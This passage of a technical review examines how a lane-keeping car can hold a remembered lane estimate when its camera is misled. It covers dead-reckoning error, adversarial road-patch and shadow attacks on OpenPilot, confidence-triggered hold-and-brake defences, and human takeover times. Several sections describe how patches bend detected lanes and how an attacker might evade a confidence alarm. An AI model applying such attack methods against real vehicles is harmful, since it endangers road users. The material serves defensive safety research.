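A slower car can hold the last trusted lane estimate for longer, but not over a greater distance. With frozen steering, the sideways error depends only on the distance travelled, so the car crosses the line after 34 m at any speed. With dead reckoning, the error from gyroscope bias accumulates over time, so a slower car has more of it when it reaches a given point. Slowing down therefore gives a driver more time to respond, but it does not help the car get across the patch on its own.

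Whether it helps to stop and wait depends on whether time or distance ends the outage. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, Zhang and Jiao (2026) simulated drones that lost their camera images either for 8 seconds or for as long as they stayed inside a dark zone 1.35 m long. Drones that stopped and waited completed 93 of 96 flights with the timed blackout and none of 96 with the dark zone. The drones could not tell which kind of outage they were in when the images disappeared. A car has the same difficulty, since spray from a passing truck clears by itself but the car has to drive past a road patch. Zhang and Jiao had their drones back up until they could see again, which is not a realistic option on a motorway.

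Ordinary lane losses can last longer than a patch. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 production models and measured how long the dashboard showed the lane as not detected. The median was 3 to 4 seconds for Honda. For Hyundai it was 5 seconds on clear markings and 14 seconds on faded ones, and many of Hyundai's outages outlasted the one-minute recordings. A 4-second hold would bridge a typical Honda outage but fewer than half of Hyundai's. The dashboard does not show exactly what the system perceives, so a car may sometimes have had a usable estimate when the display showed none.

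### Where the remembered lane runs out

The calculation so far assumes that the car has a correct lane estimate for the whole patch, but the estimate extends only as far as the car's last trusted view. OpenPilot plans 100 m ahead, which lasts 3.3 seconds at 30 m/s, and only part of that plan may be trustworthy. If the certificate covered only the clean road in front of the patch, the trusted estimate ends after 40 m, where the patch begins.

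Beyond that point the car has to extrapolate, usually by assuming the road's curvature stays the same. If the road instead starts to bend with a 1,000 m radius at the edge of the patch, the extrapolation alone is 0.65 m off after the car has crossed the 36 m. Together with the 0.40 m error from dead reckoning, this takes the car well over the line. If the bend builds up gradually over 100 m, the extrapolation error is only 0.08 m.

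Road design therefore makes holding the estimate for longer more plausible. Kang, Lee and Chung (2014) note in *Lane estimation using a vehicle kinematic lateral motion model* that earlier methods of predicting a virtual lane could cope with a camera failure of up to several sampling periods. To bridge longer failures, their own method requires the predicted lane to follow a clothoid, a curve whose curvature changes steadily with distance. This rules out some wrong extrapolations, but it cannot reveal a bend that the camera has not captured.

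If the alarm comes after the patch has added a false bend of 1,000 m radius to the remembered lane, dead reckoning will steer the car accurately along that bend, and the car will reach the real lane line in about a second. Jiao and colleagues' cache of seven frames gives limited protection, because a filter that waits for five bad frames leaves only two older frames in the cache, and one that waits for seven leaves none.

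The car could instead carry an older estimate forward by dead reckoning. Going back a full second would shorten the hold from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds and leave 30 m less of remembered road. That seems worthwhile if alarms are often late. In the cars that Yang and colleagues studied, however, the dashboard never reported a loss in half of the episodes in which a separate vision system had low confidence in the lane, so nothing would have triggered a hold. When the dashboard did report a loss, it usually did so within a second.

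### Tests of steering through lost lane markings

Li and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that included real control hardware. The simulated car drove at 25 m/s on curved and nearly straight roads, and its camera failed every 10 seconds for varying lengths of time. The predicted lane differed from the sensor's by at most 2 cm sideways and about 0.02° in heading. Bad camera readings caused sudden jumps in the steering when the car did not use the prediction, but the steering stayed smooth when it did.

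They also drove a real car at 60 to 70 km/h around a 4 km course with bends of 250 and 400 m radius. The predicted lane followed the camera's lane well on straights and bends, but they give no error figures for this test and do not show how the error grew during a failure. They accept that the prediction gets worse when the camera is out for a long time. Neither test included an attacker. The results support holding the estimate through brief dropouts, but they are weak evidence for holding it for 4 seconds.

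The more recent *BEV-ODOM2* (2025) measures a vehicle's movement from camera images and reports the sideways error after a longer gap, 10 seconds of dead reckoning. On one group of four test drives, the median error stayed below 0.50 m, which would fit within the motorway margin. Half of the trials had errors above the median, though, so some may have exceeded the margin. The method also relies on a camera, which the car can no longer trust.

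A car that loses only part of the lane sometimes doesn't need a full hold. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) describes road tests in which some cars in this situation kept planning from whatever they still detected with confidence. Others missed the line or mistook a different one for it, and deviated widely. Some cars also could not stay centred in sharp bends, possibly because of caps on steering torque or steering speed. Such a car would drift in those bends even with a perfect lane estimate, and the equations do not account for this.

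### When to end the hold

A fixed time limit is the crudest rule. Zhang and Jiao gave their drones 12 seconds, which would be far too long for the car in the example. A limit short enough for a narrow local road would leave most of the margin on a motorway unused.

The error equation gives a better rule. The designer sets the largest plausible value for each error, and the car continuously calculates the largest sideways error that could result. The hold must end before this reaches the lateral margin. *LSM* (2024), a proposed safety measure for lane detection, treats a vehicle as about to leave the lane once its deviation exceeds 80% of the allowable amount. In the example, 80% of the margin is 0.59 m. The sideways error reaches this after 3.4 seconds with dead reckoning and after 1.0 second with frozen steering on the sudden bend.

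Once the car passes the end of its trusted view, the limit should also account for the sharpest bend the road type allows. If the trusted view ended after 40 m and the sharpest bend has a 1,000 m radius, the hold has to end after 2.1 seconds, when the car is 13 m short of the far edge of the 36 m patch.

The rule is only as accurate as its error values. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a simulated tractor that navigated by dead reckoning for 20 seconds after losing its satellite signal. Its software increased the assumed noise in proportion to the time since the loss, using a hand-tuned factor. The paper acknowledges that this method would understate the uncertainty after a long outage, and that a real tractor would need a documented limit on its drift to determine when it needs a new position fix.

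The clock should start at the last trusted frame, not at the alarm, because the error has been growing since that frame. Zhang and Jiao did this with their drones. They also kept the original starting time if the images came back only briefly, and required three further good updates before treating the view as restored. It would also make sense for a car to compare the returning lane estimate with the remembered one. If the two differ by more than the error limit allows, one of them is wrong, and the car should not simply steer towards the new one.

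To end a hold safely, the car must also start its next response early enough. Li, Lin and Liu (2021), in *Lane Departure Prediction Based on Closed-Loop Vehicle Dynamics*, predict the car's path from its current state and actual steering law, so that the system can ask the driver to take over before the car leaves the lane. The car can use the error limit in the same way. If the next response needs T seconds, the car should start it while the limit for T seconds later is still acceptable. With the 2.5-second reaction time from Sato and colleagues, the car in the example would have to alert the driver within 0.9 seconds of the last trusted frame.

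By then the car has not yet reached the patch and cannot determine how long it is. It has detected 18 bad frames. If false alarms cluster as in the earlier illustration, about 12 runs of them an hour would last that long. If the car alerts the driver in time for every hold that might run out, most alerts will be for holds that would have ended on their own.

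## Closed-loop simulation: road patches against a car that holds and slows

The calculated limits assume that the car gets no useful information from its camera during a hold. But a car crossing a road patch still receives about 20 lane estimates a second, some of them only partly wrong, and it can brake while it steers. Few researchers have simulated a car that holds and brakes at the same time, and most of the evidence comes from one kind of attack on one driver-assistance system, OpenPilot.

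### Why each command has to change the next image

The easiest way to test a lane detector is to feed it recorded images and compare its output with the correct lines. This is open-loop evaluation, which *AD²* describes as insufficient for driving systems. The recording stays the same whatever the steering software does. On a real road, steering moves the car, so the next image shows the road from a new position. If a patch turns the car to the left, the camera moves left too, and the patch has to mislead the detector again from there. This feedback can also help the car recover. Once it has drifted to the right, the middle of the lane appears further to the left, and an accurate lane estimate brings it back.

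Researchers close the loop in two ways. They use a driving simulator that draws each frame from the car's current position, or they take a recorded drive, calculate where the car would have gone under attack, and warp each frame to show the road from there. Warping keeps the texture of real roads but distorts the picture and leaves gaps. Jiao and colleagues found that they could not test braking this way, because the recording fixes the car's speed.

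Sato and Chen tested four lane detectors on separate images and in closed-loop simulation to measure how much the loop matters. With a misleading line drawn on the road, LaneATT had the highest accuracy on separate images, placing 78% of lane points correctly. It did worst in the loop, where the drawn line moved the car by more than 0.735 m in 95% of runs. With PolyLaneNet, which had the lowest accuracy on clean images, the car moved that far in only 48% of runs.

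The usual accuracy score counts a point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line. A detected line that runs parallel to the true line but outside that limit scores badly but hardly turns the car. A line that starts in the right place and then bends away can score better and do more harm. PolyLaneNet also tends to predict straight lines, which helps on motorways but might not on a winding road. The simulation also had errors. Even without an attack, the car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of runs, depending on the detector.

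Detection rates measured on separate images, such as the 90% for Xu and colleagues' lane verifier, therefore do not show how far a car would move before or after an alarm.

### OpenPilot with no fallback

Later work tries to mitigate the dirty road patch attack. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, first tried it on three motorway drives with a patch 3.6 m wide and 36 m long. OpenPilot left its lane after 0.9 seconds at 126 km/h, 1.0 second at 105 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 72 km/h. The car travelled about 26 to 32 m in each case before leaving the lane.

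In the full study, Sato and colleagues used 40 recorded clips, half from motorways and half from local roads, and attacked each to the left and to the right. An attack succeeded if it used up the lateral margin (0.735 m on a motorway, 0.285 m on a local road) within the 2.5-second reaction time. The patches were 5.4 m wide and up to 36 m long, and began 7 m in front of the car. Because the patches were wider than the lane, the researchers redrew the real lane lines on top of them.

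The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 cases, and two stronger ones succeeded in all of them. Success took about 0.9 seconds on average. Shorter patches worked less often, but a 12 m patch still succeeded in 66% of cases. At 108 km/h a car crosses 12 m in 0.4 seconds, so even a short hold could be worthwhile if it starts in time.

Sato and colleagues also ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator with a 70 m patch. The car started 50 or 100 m before the patch, at nine different positions across the lane. It first steered towards the middle, as it should, and then followed the patch to the left. In every run it hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck.

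Nobody in these experiments drove a real car over a full-size patch. Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The software output a steering command of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had predicted. Separately, they fitted OpenPilot to a 2019 Toyota Camry and fed the software the false lane estimates from their simulation while the car drove at about 45 km/h. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten trials, and in none of ten trials without the false estimates.

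The Camry's lane departure warning never sounded because it used the same corrupted lane estimate as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. A fallback therefore needs an alarm that works even when the lane estimate is wrong.

Sato and colleagues tried five methods of cleaning up the image first, including compression and blurring. At any setting mild enough to leave normal driving intact, at least 99% of the attacks still worked.

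The simulator tests used OpenPilot 0.6.6, and the software has changed a great deal since, so these results are now mainly a historical measure of how vulnerable cars were. They still matter here because the only detailed test of a car that holds and slows uses the same attack.

### The confidence score as an alarm

In *WIP*, a short work-in-progress paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) looked for a sign of the attack inside OpenPilot. They placed a patch in a driving simulator and recorded the confidence score for each lane line. Both scores fell sharply about 10 m before the car reached the patch, while it was still driving straight. The car then drifted by more than a metre and returned to its lane after the patch.

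At 72 km/h, ten metres of notice gives the car only half a second before it reaches the patch, and at 108 km/h a third of a second, compared with 1.33 seconds in the earlier example.

The drop in confidence also explains part of the steering error. OpenPilot relies more on its predicted path when its confidence in the lane lines is low, and the patch had bent that path too.

When Liang and colleagues allowed the patch to alter 30% or 50% of its pixels, the car left the lane. At 10%, it stayed in the lane but was less steady. They report that confidence hardly changes when an attack is ineffective. If this holds generally, it is useful because the alarm would not go off for patches that do little harm. However, they tested only patches designed to bend the path, not patches designed to keep confidence high.

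### How the car of Jiao and colleagues holds and slows

Jiao and colleagues turned the drop in confidence into a trigger and built a response around it. In each cycle the software works as follows:

1. It compares the overall confidence with a threshold. Above the threshold, OpenPilot drives as usual. Below it, the remaining steps apply. One of the two printed algorithms has this comparison the wrong way round, but the text and the other algorithm are clear.
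2. It takes the lane lines from the most confident of the seven frames in its cache.
3. It estimates how uncertain each point on the lines is. One part of the uncertainty comes from the spread that the network itself predicts for a point. For the other part, the software runs the network 20 times, each time with a random 20% of its units switched off, and measures how much the answers vary.
4. It moves each line inwards by its uncertainty. Because distant points are less certain, the two shifted lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a triangle of road that should lie inside the lane.
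5. It plans a path between the shifted lines and mixes it with OpenPilot's own path.
6. It brakes as hard as it is allowed to, down to a minimum speed. The controller meanwhile avoids sharp steering and keeps the car away from the shifted lines.

The uncertainty in step 3 is the sum of two variances,

σ² = σ²_data + σ²_model,

and the path in step 5 is

path = (1 − c) × bounded path + c × OpenPilot's path,

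where c is the confidence. If c is 0.2, the bounded path gets 80% of the weight. This reverses OpenPilot's usual response to low confidence. The whole procedure ran at about 20 frames a second, which matches OpenPilot's normal rate.

### What the response achieved

Jiao and colleagues first tested their version of OpenPilot on a recorded drive along a straight four-lane motorway at 72 km/h. The original OpenPilot drifted by more than 1.5 m, and their version reduced this by 66.8%, to roughly half a metre. Adding the cache reduced the drift further, but they don't say by how much. The car did not brake in this test, so the improvement came entirely from steering.

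In the simulator, they could add braking. They placed patches 40, 80 and 120 m down the road and let between 25% and 100% of the pixels vary. The original OpenPilot drifted by 0.8 to 1.2 m, enough to cross the line every time. The new response reduced the drift by 55% to 91%, to between 0.1 and 0.4 m.

All of these results fit within the motorway margin of 0.735 m, but the worst would exceed the 0.285 m margin that Sato and colleagues use for local roads. Jiao and colleagues did not test cars that start off-centre.

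The experiment shows that a car can cross a patch without leaving its lane, even with no trustworthy camera image and no help from the driver. It is much less clear which part of the response kept the car in its lane.

### Was it the hold?

At 72 km/h the car travels 7 m in the 0.35 seconds that the cache covers. If confidence falls 10 m before the patch, the last frame from before the drop leaves the cache about 3 m before the patch begins, unless braking has already slowed the car a good deal. The hold in the strict sense ends there, and the software then chooses the best of seven frames that all have low confidence.

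At constant speed, the car takes 5.3 seconds to travel from the drop in confidence to the far end of the 96 m patch, about 15 times the cache's duration. By the earlier calculation, dead reckoning with a good gyroscope could guide the car for about 5.1 seconds at this speed before it might touch the line. A longer hold might therefore have worked, but Jiao and colleagues did not try one.

Braking does not obviously explain the smaller drift either. A car that follows a wrong path slowly still ends up in the wrong place, and the recorded drive showed a large improvement without any braking. The simulation also had no driver to use the extra time that braking gives. Jiao and colleagues do not give the maximum deceleration or the minimum speed, so it is hard to tell how much the car slowed. Their pseudo-code takes the smaller of the reduced speed and the minimum speed, which would let the car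 go slower than the minimum. They presumably meant the larger.

That leaves the uncertainty bounds as the most likely cause. Over the patch, the camera probably still supplied some usable information about the nearest part of the lane, and the software gave that part more weight because its uncertainty was lower. If so, the result supports careful use of a doubtful lane estimate more than holding an old one.

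### What a better attacker might do

Jiao and colleagues used patches that Sato and colleagues' method had optimised against ordinary OpenPilot. An attacker who knew about the new response could look for a pattern that bends the detected lane lines while keeping confidence above the threshold. If the attacker found one, the car would neither hold nor brake. Nobody has shown that such a pattern exists for OpenPilot, but a confidence score, unlike a certificate, cannot guarantee that none does, because the score comes from the network under attack.

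The bounds may have a weakness of their own. As printed, the formula for the bounded path gives more weight to whichever line is less uncertain. Suppose the car is in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, with an uncertainty of 0.2 m for the left line and 0.6 m for the right. The shifted lines then lie 1.6 m to the left and 1.2 m to the right, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The bounded path is

0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.9 m

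to the left of the car, which is more than the motorway margin. Mixing in OpenPilot's path would reduce this, and so would the controller's tendency to stay away from the lines. The actual code may also correct for it. But if it follows the printed formula, an attacker could move the car by making one line look doubtful, without bending either of them.

Faint paint also lowers confidence, which makes the car brake as hard as it can even when there is no attack. Jiao and colleagues report that the car drove normally on a clean road, but they give no false-alarm rate for worn markings or shadows. They also simulated no traffic behind the car. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind hits the one in front whenever its driver takes longer to react than the gap between them in seconds. An unnecessary emergency stop could therefore be more dangerous than the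 faint paint itself.

### A newer OpenPilot with a simulated driver

Nobody appears to have repeated Jiao and colleagues' experiment on a current driving model. The closest newer work is *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), in which Chen, Xiao and colleagues ran OpenPilot 0.9.7 in a closed loop and added a driver and several safety functions. While the car was on the patch area, they altered the network's output by amounts taken from earlier attacks, rather than drawing a patch. The study therefore shows what might rescue a misled car, but not whether a real patch would mislead this version of OpenPilot.

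The car drove at 80 km/h towards a slower car. When the researchers changed the network's curvature output and nothing intervened, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in all 120 runs. The simulated driver steered back to the middle of the lane 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning or after the car came within half a metre of a line. Another attack also falsified the distance to the car in front. The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

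| Intervention | False curvature | False curvature and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 53% | 52% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 41% | 42% |
| Neural network as backup controller | 40% | 23% |

Each figure rests on about 120 runs, so gaps of less than about 12 percentage points could be chance.

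In the right-hand column, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, while the driver combined with emergency braking and limits on the commands that the car would accept prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues conclude that the braking got in the driver's way. Their figures do not really support this, because the driver with the limits but no braking prevented even fewer, 38%, so adding braking to that pair improved the result. Interventions can clearly conflict, but here something about the limits seems to have hurt, and the paper does not explain what.

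Emergency braking prevented some lane departures only because there was a car ahead. The misled car accelerated towards it, braked automatically, and stopped before leaving the lane.

The backup controller is the closest thing in the study to an automatic fallback. It took over when its commands had differed from OpenPilot's for long enough, and the researchers assumed that it received correct lane positions from an independent sensor. Even with that information, the car had an accident in 60% of the runs with false curvature. When only the distance to the car in front was false, the backup prevented nearly all the front collisions but raised the share of runs that ended in a lane departure or side collision from 17.5% to 66%.

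A simulated driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by false curvature, compared with 48% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. These reaction times are assumed, and experiments with real drivers are needed to tell which is realistic. The simulated driver also received no takeover request, because OpenPilot never abstained and kept steering by the false curvature.

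The newer version also creates a practical problem for the cache. Chen and colleagues describe a network that plans the car's path directly from the camera image, and they attacked the curvature it outputs. If lane lines no longer determine the steering, storing old ones would help little. The car would have to store a planned path instead. Its designer would also need a new alarm unless the confidence scores still fall near a patch, and these tests could not show whether they do.

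### Other driving models

Some recent closed-loop studies test a wider range of driving software but don't include a fallback. Zhang and colleagues tested natural illusions on OpenPilot and on LMDrive, which drives using a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together). In one set of OpenPilot runs, damaged road surfaces pushed the car more than 0.285 m off course within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames. LMDrive failed the same test in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without. The simulations started only 5 to 10 m before each illusion, which would leave little time for an alarm and a response.

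The researchers also built the scenes on a tabletop. A small robot with a conventional lane detector completed 32 of 40 runs on normal surfaces and 9 of 40 with illusions. It moved at only 0.2 m/s, so low speed alone was not enough to prevent the failures.

An attacker may be able to mislead a lane-keeping car without touching the road. In *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues (2024) simulated strips of sunlight within a shadow that resembled lane lines. A 20 m strip took the car off the road in every run at speeds above about 16 km/h. Only strips of at least 30 m caused collisions, in 60% to 100% of runs. Such strips are long and narrow, so a certificate designed for a compact patch might not cover them.

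Current models fail in different ways. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes patches on a simulated road that made several driving agents stop, whereas OpenPilot had swerved. Patches of random noise did not have this effect, nor did patches that the researchers had not adjusted for the simulator's lighting. The agents had no alarm or fallback, and stopped because the patch changed their driving decision. A fallback that brakes would not protect them from this attack, since the attacker wants them to brake.

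## Driver experiments: how quickly and how well people take over steering

Chen and colleagues had to assume how quickly a driver reacts. Other researchers have timed real people, nearly always in driving simulators. Most sounded an alarm and measured how long the driver took to respond. A smaller group made the steering go wrong without warning and waited for the driver to notice, which is closer to what happens when a road patch misleads a car that has no defence.

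### What the clock measures

A driver who takes over has to notice the signal, look at the road, put their hands on the wheel, understand the situation, and then steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gold, Damböck and colleagues measured four intervals in 2013. These ended when the driver's gaze first responded, when the eyes reached the road, when the hands reached the wheel, and when the driver intervened. Gold and colleagues counted turning the steering wheel by 2° or pressing the brake pedal by 10% as an intervention, and many later experimenters adopted the same thresholds.

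Takeover time is the last and longest of the four. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) use it in their review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, and leave out work that defines it differently. They note that the time people need to get their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, probably because that movement is close to a reflex. The differences arise later, when the driver has to understand the situation and decide what to do.

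Zhang and colleagues also accept a button press as an intervention, and some experimenters time only that. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) stopped timing when the driver pulled a trigger behind the wheel. Pulling a trigger is a weaker sign of control than turning the wheel, because a driver can do it before deciding where to steer. None of these measures includes the time it takes to bring a drifting car back to the middle of its lane.

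### Takeover times after a request

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments, in which a total of 4,556 participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals while the car drove. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers.

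Many of the experimenters changed one factor and kept the rest the same, which gives the best evidence of what slows takeovers. The table shows the average change in mean takeover time.

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
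| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer experiments. Even so, a car that abstains should do more than light up a dashboard symbol, because the delay from a purely visual signal would use up all of the 1.33 seconds the car at 108 km/h has before it reaches the patch.

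The benefit of a request over no request looks small, but the comparison favors no request because a critical event on the road prompted the drivers who received none. When a car stops trusting its lane estimate and begins a hold, the driver has nothing comparable to react to.

People respond more slowly when they have more time, which Zhang and colleagues explain by distinguishing a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do it at once. Drivers who are not in a hurry check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. In the least urgent experiment the researchers found, which used a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

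Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, set out to measure unhurried handovers and also reviewed 25 earlier experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that the 87 takeover times in that review averaged 2.96 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds. When drivers had 3, 4, 6 or 7 seconds to take over, they took on average 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively, or between 38% and 51% of the time available.

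Drivers given little time to take over can respond quickly but badly. In several experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues, including the one by Gold and colleagues, people responded fast but braked or steered violently. Zhang and colleagues also summarise two earlier reviews of how much time is enough. Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything below 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds adequate. A hold alone cannot provide either, because dead reckoning lasts only 4.0 seconds at 108 km/h and 6.0 seconds at 54 km/h.

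### The slow tail

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers. Takeover times are skewed, with many slightly faster than average and a few much slower. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles published since 2010, warn that budgets based on averages give slower drivers too little time.

The size of the tail can be estimated from a correction in the meta-analysis. When experimenters had reported only a median, Zhang and colleagues multiplied it by 1.123 to get a mean, a ratio they took from 14 experiments that gave both. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has this kind of skew, the ratio also fixes the spread:

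mean / median = e^(σ²/2) = 1.123, so σ ≈ 0.48,

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.4 seconds, but one response in 20 takes longer than 5.3 seconds and one in 100 longer than 7.4 seconds. About 40% are slower than the mean.

These figures are rough, and Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot establish a safe time budget. In real driving, the slowest takeovers probably take longer than the experiments suggest. The averages leave out anyone who never responds before the collision, because that person has no takeover time. The experiments also include hardly any drivers who have fallen asleep, the kind of extreme case that causes crashes.

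Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. For example, people may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds a buffer.

Some of the prediction already works in a simulator. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks on the 10 seconds before each request, using eye movements, heart rate, sweat on the skin, vehicle data and a questionnaire. The networks predicted with 96% accuracy whether the driver would respond, and sorted takeover times into three classes with 93% accuracy. For a lane-keeping car, the available time depends mainly on the hold. If the car predicts that the driver will need 6 seconds, it cannot extend a 4-second hold to match, but it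 could slow down at once instead of waiting for a response that will probably come too late.

### When the steering fails silently

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a lane-keeping failure. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds sat in a stationary simulator and supervised a car that steered itself round a bend with a radius of 80 m, at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) on a road 3 m wide. At some point in each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, so that it began to drift towards the edge without any alarm. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take control.

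Each person completed 192 trials, half of them while listening for target letters in a stream of spoken ones. The researchers varied the severity of the failure by changing F, the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. Without the listening task, the average time left when the driver took over was about

0.33 + 0.36F seconds.

Subtracting this from F gives the average response time, 0.64F − 0.33 seconds. For three of the failures that they repeated most often, the equations give these values:

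| Time to leave the road if nobody acts | Average response time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |

Drivers had more time when the failure was milder, and they used almost two-thirds of the extra time before they acted. One explanation Mole and colleagues consider is that drivers respond to accumulated error, so a small error has to last longer before they act. Responses to mild failures also varied more.

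Most of that variation (61%) came from individuals responding differently from one trial to the next, and 35% came from differences between people, so a car could not solve the problem by learning that its owner is usually quick.

Drivers left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). Mole and colleagues used the measured variation to estimate how often a wider population would do so, counting any takeover with less than half a second left as unsuccessful. For F = 2 seconds, they predicted that 1.3% of drivers would leave the lane, or 4.4% with the listening task. They regard these as best-case figures, because the participants had seen many failures and had little else to look at. When they added 1 second for surprise, they predicted that more than 75% of failures would lead to a lane exit in their two examples: a car that stops turning on a typical rural bend and one that does so on a motorway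 bend. The 1-second figure comes from planned takeovers, so it is an assumption here.

### The same failures at motorway speed

A gyroscope bias turns a car off course the same way as the constant error in this experiment, so the experiment can be roughly compared with the car at 108 km/h. Mole and colleagues measured F to the moment when the middle of the car would cross the edge, whereas the lateral margin runs out when the side of the car reaches the edge.

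If the steering freezes as the road enters a bend with a 1,000 m radius, the side of the car touches the line after 1.1 seconds and the middle crosses it after 1.9 seconds. A crossing time of 1.9 seconds is slightly outside the range of the experiment, but the equation gives an average response time of 0.9 seconds for it. The average driver would therefore respond about a quarter of a second before the side of the car touches the line, but drivers in the experiment needed 0.64 seconds on average to turn the wheel to its first peak. That would be soon enough to limit the departure but probably not to prevent it.

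The result is no better when the car drifts slowly under dead reckoning. The middle of the car would cross the line after 7.1 seconds, which predicts that the driver will respond after 4.2 seconds, but the side of the car touches the line after 4.0 seconds. A hold that drifts gently could therefore take the car over the line before a supervising driver decides anything is wrong. Real drivers might do better because they sense where the sides of their car are, while the simulator showed no car body. But a designer should not count on the driver to notice the end of a silent hold.

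### Straights, distraction and warnings

Mole and colleagues tested only curves. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019) studied failures without a takeover warning during a simulated drive. They compared drivers who had a visual task unrelated to driving with drivers who had to watch the road for a vigilance task. Mole and colleagues report that responses in this study were slower and more variable on straight roads than on curves. A car that stops steering on a curve heads for the line at once, but on a straight road it may stay in its lane for some time, so the driver has neither an urgent reason to act nor an obvious sign of the failure.

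Drivers who were busy with the other task also responded later and left the lane more often, according to the summary in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026). Mole and colleagues count this experiment among those that used only a visual signal. A driver who is looking elsewhere will miss such a signal, so the failure is effectively silent. The same is true of a lane symbol that changes colour on the dashboard.

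Shen and Neyens of Clemson University tested 48 people in a simulator, Canadian Underwriter reports. Participants drove either manually or with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and either watched a film or did not. The researchers then made the car leave its lane. Drivers using automation responded more slowly, stayed out of the lane longer and did worse on how far they turned the wheel, according to Davey (2017). Watching the film made their responses worse still. The automation itself therefore seems to impair drivers' responses, even when they have nothing else to do.

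In the worst result, cited in the survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not prevent a lane departure. In another experiment cited there, even people who were watching the road strayed out of their lane. The Leeds figure was far lower, at 0.25%, but those drivers knew that a failure was coming in every trial and had dozens of chances to practise. The first failure on an ordinary drive is probably closer to the 75% experiment.

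According to the survey, an explicit request to take over helps because it makes drivers look at the road ahead and at their mirrors, and it works better through more than one sense. A car that detects it has lost the lane can avoid failing silently by starting an audible request while it is still holding its course accurately, before there is any drift to notice. A patch that triggers no alarm is harder to deal with, because the driver can only go by the car's movement.

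### Supervising and distracted drivers

In the data collected by Zhang and colleagues, takeover time averaged 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Part of the gap arises because researchers more often gave people another task and a longer time budget in experiments at the higher levels. In a statistical model that adjusts for several of these differences, the estimated time for a typical urgent takeover is still longer at Level 3 (2.15 seconds) than at Level 2 (1.62 seconds).

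Using a handheld device can delay takeover about as much as the step from Level 2 to Level 3. In the same model, the device adds 0.56 seconds, and in the direct comparisons it adds 1.33 seconds. A Level 2 driver holding a phone may therefore take as long to respond as a Level 3 driver, and may have less time to do it.

A task that leaves the eyes and hands free has a smaller effect. The listening task in Leeds delayed the response by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and made the first steering correction about 12% smaller than an undistracted driver's at the same point. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of purely auditory or mental tasks across their much more varied set of studies. A conversation or a podcast is probably a minor problem for a driver who is looking at the road.

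The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which participants had to keep at least one hand on the wheel, so its Level 2 average describes hands-free supervision. Drivers who are already holding the wheel may well be faster. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, such drivers responded to the most severe of the repeated failures in about 1.1 seconds, but they had also had practice, so it is impossible to tell how much their hand position contributed.

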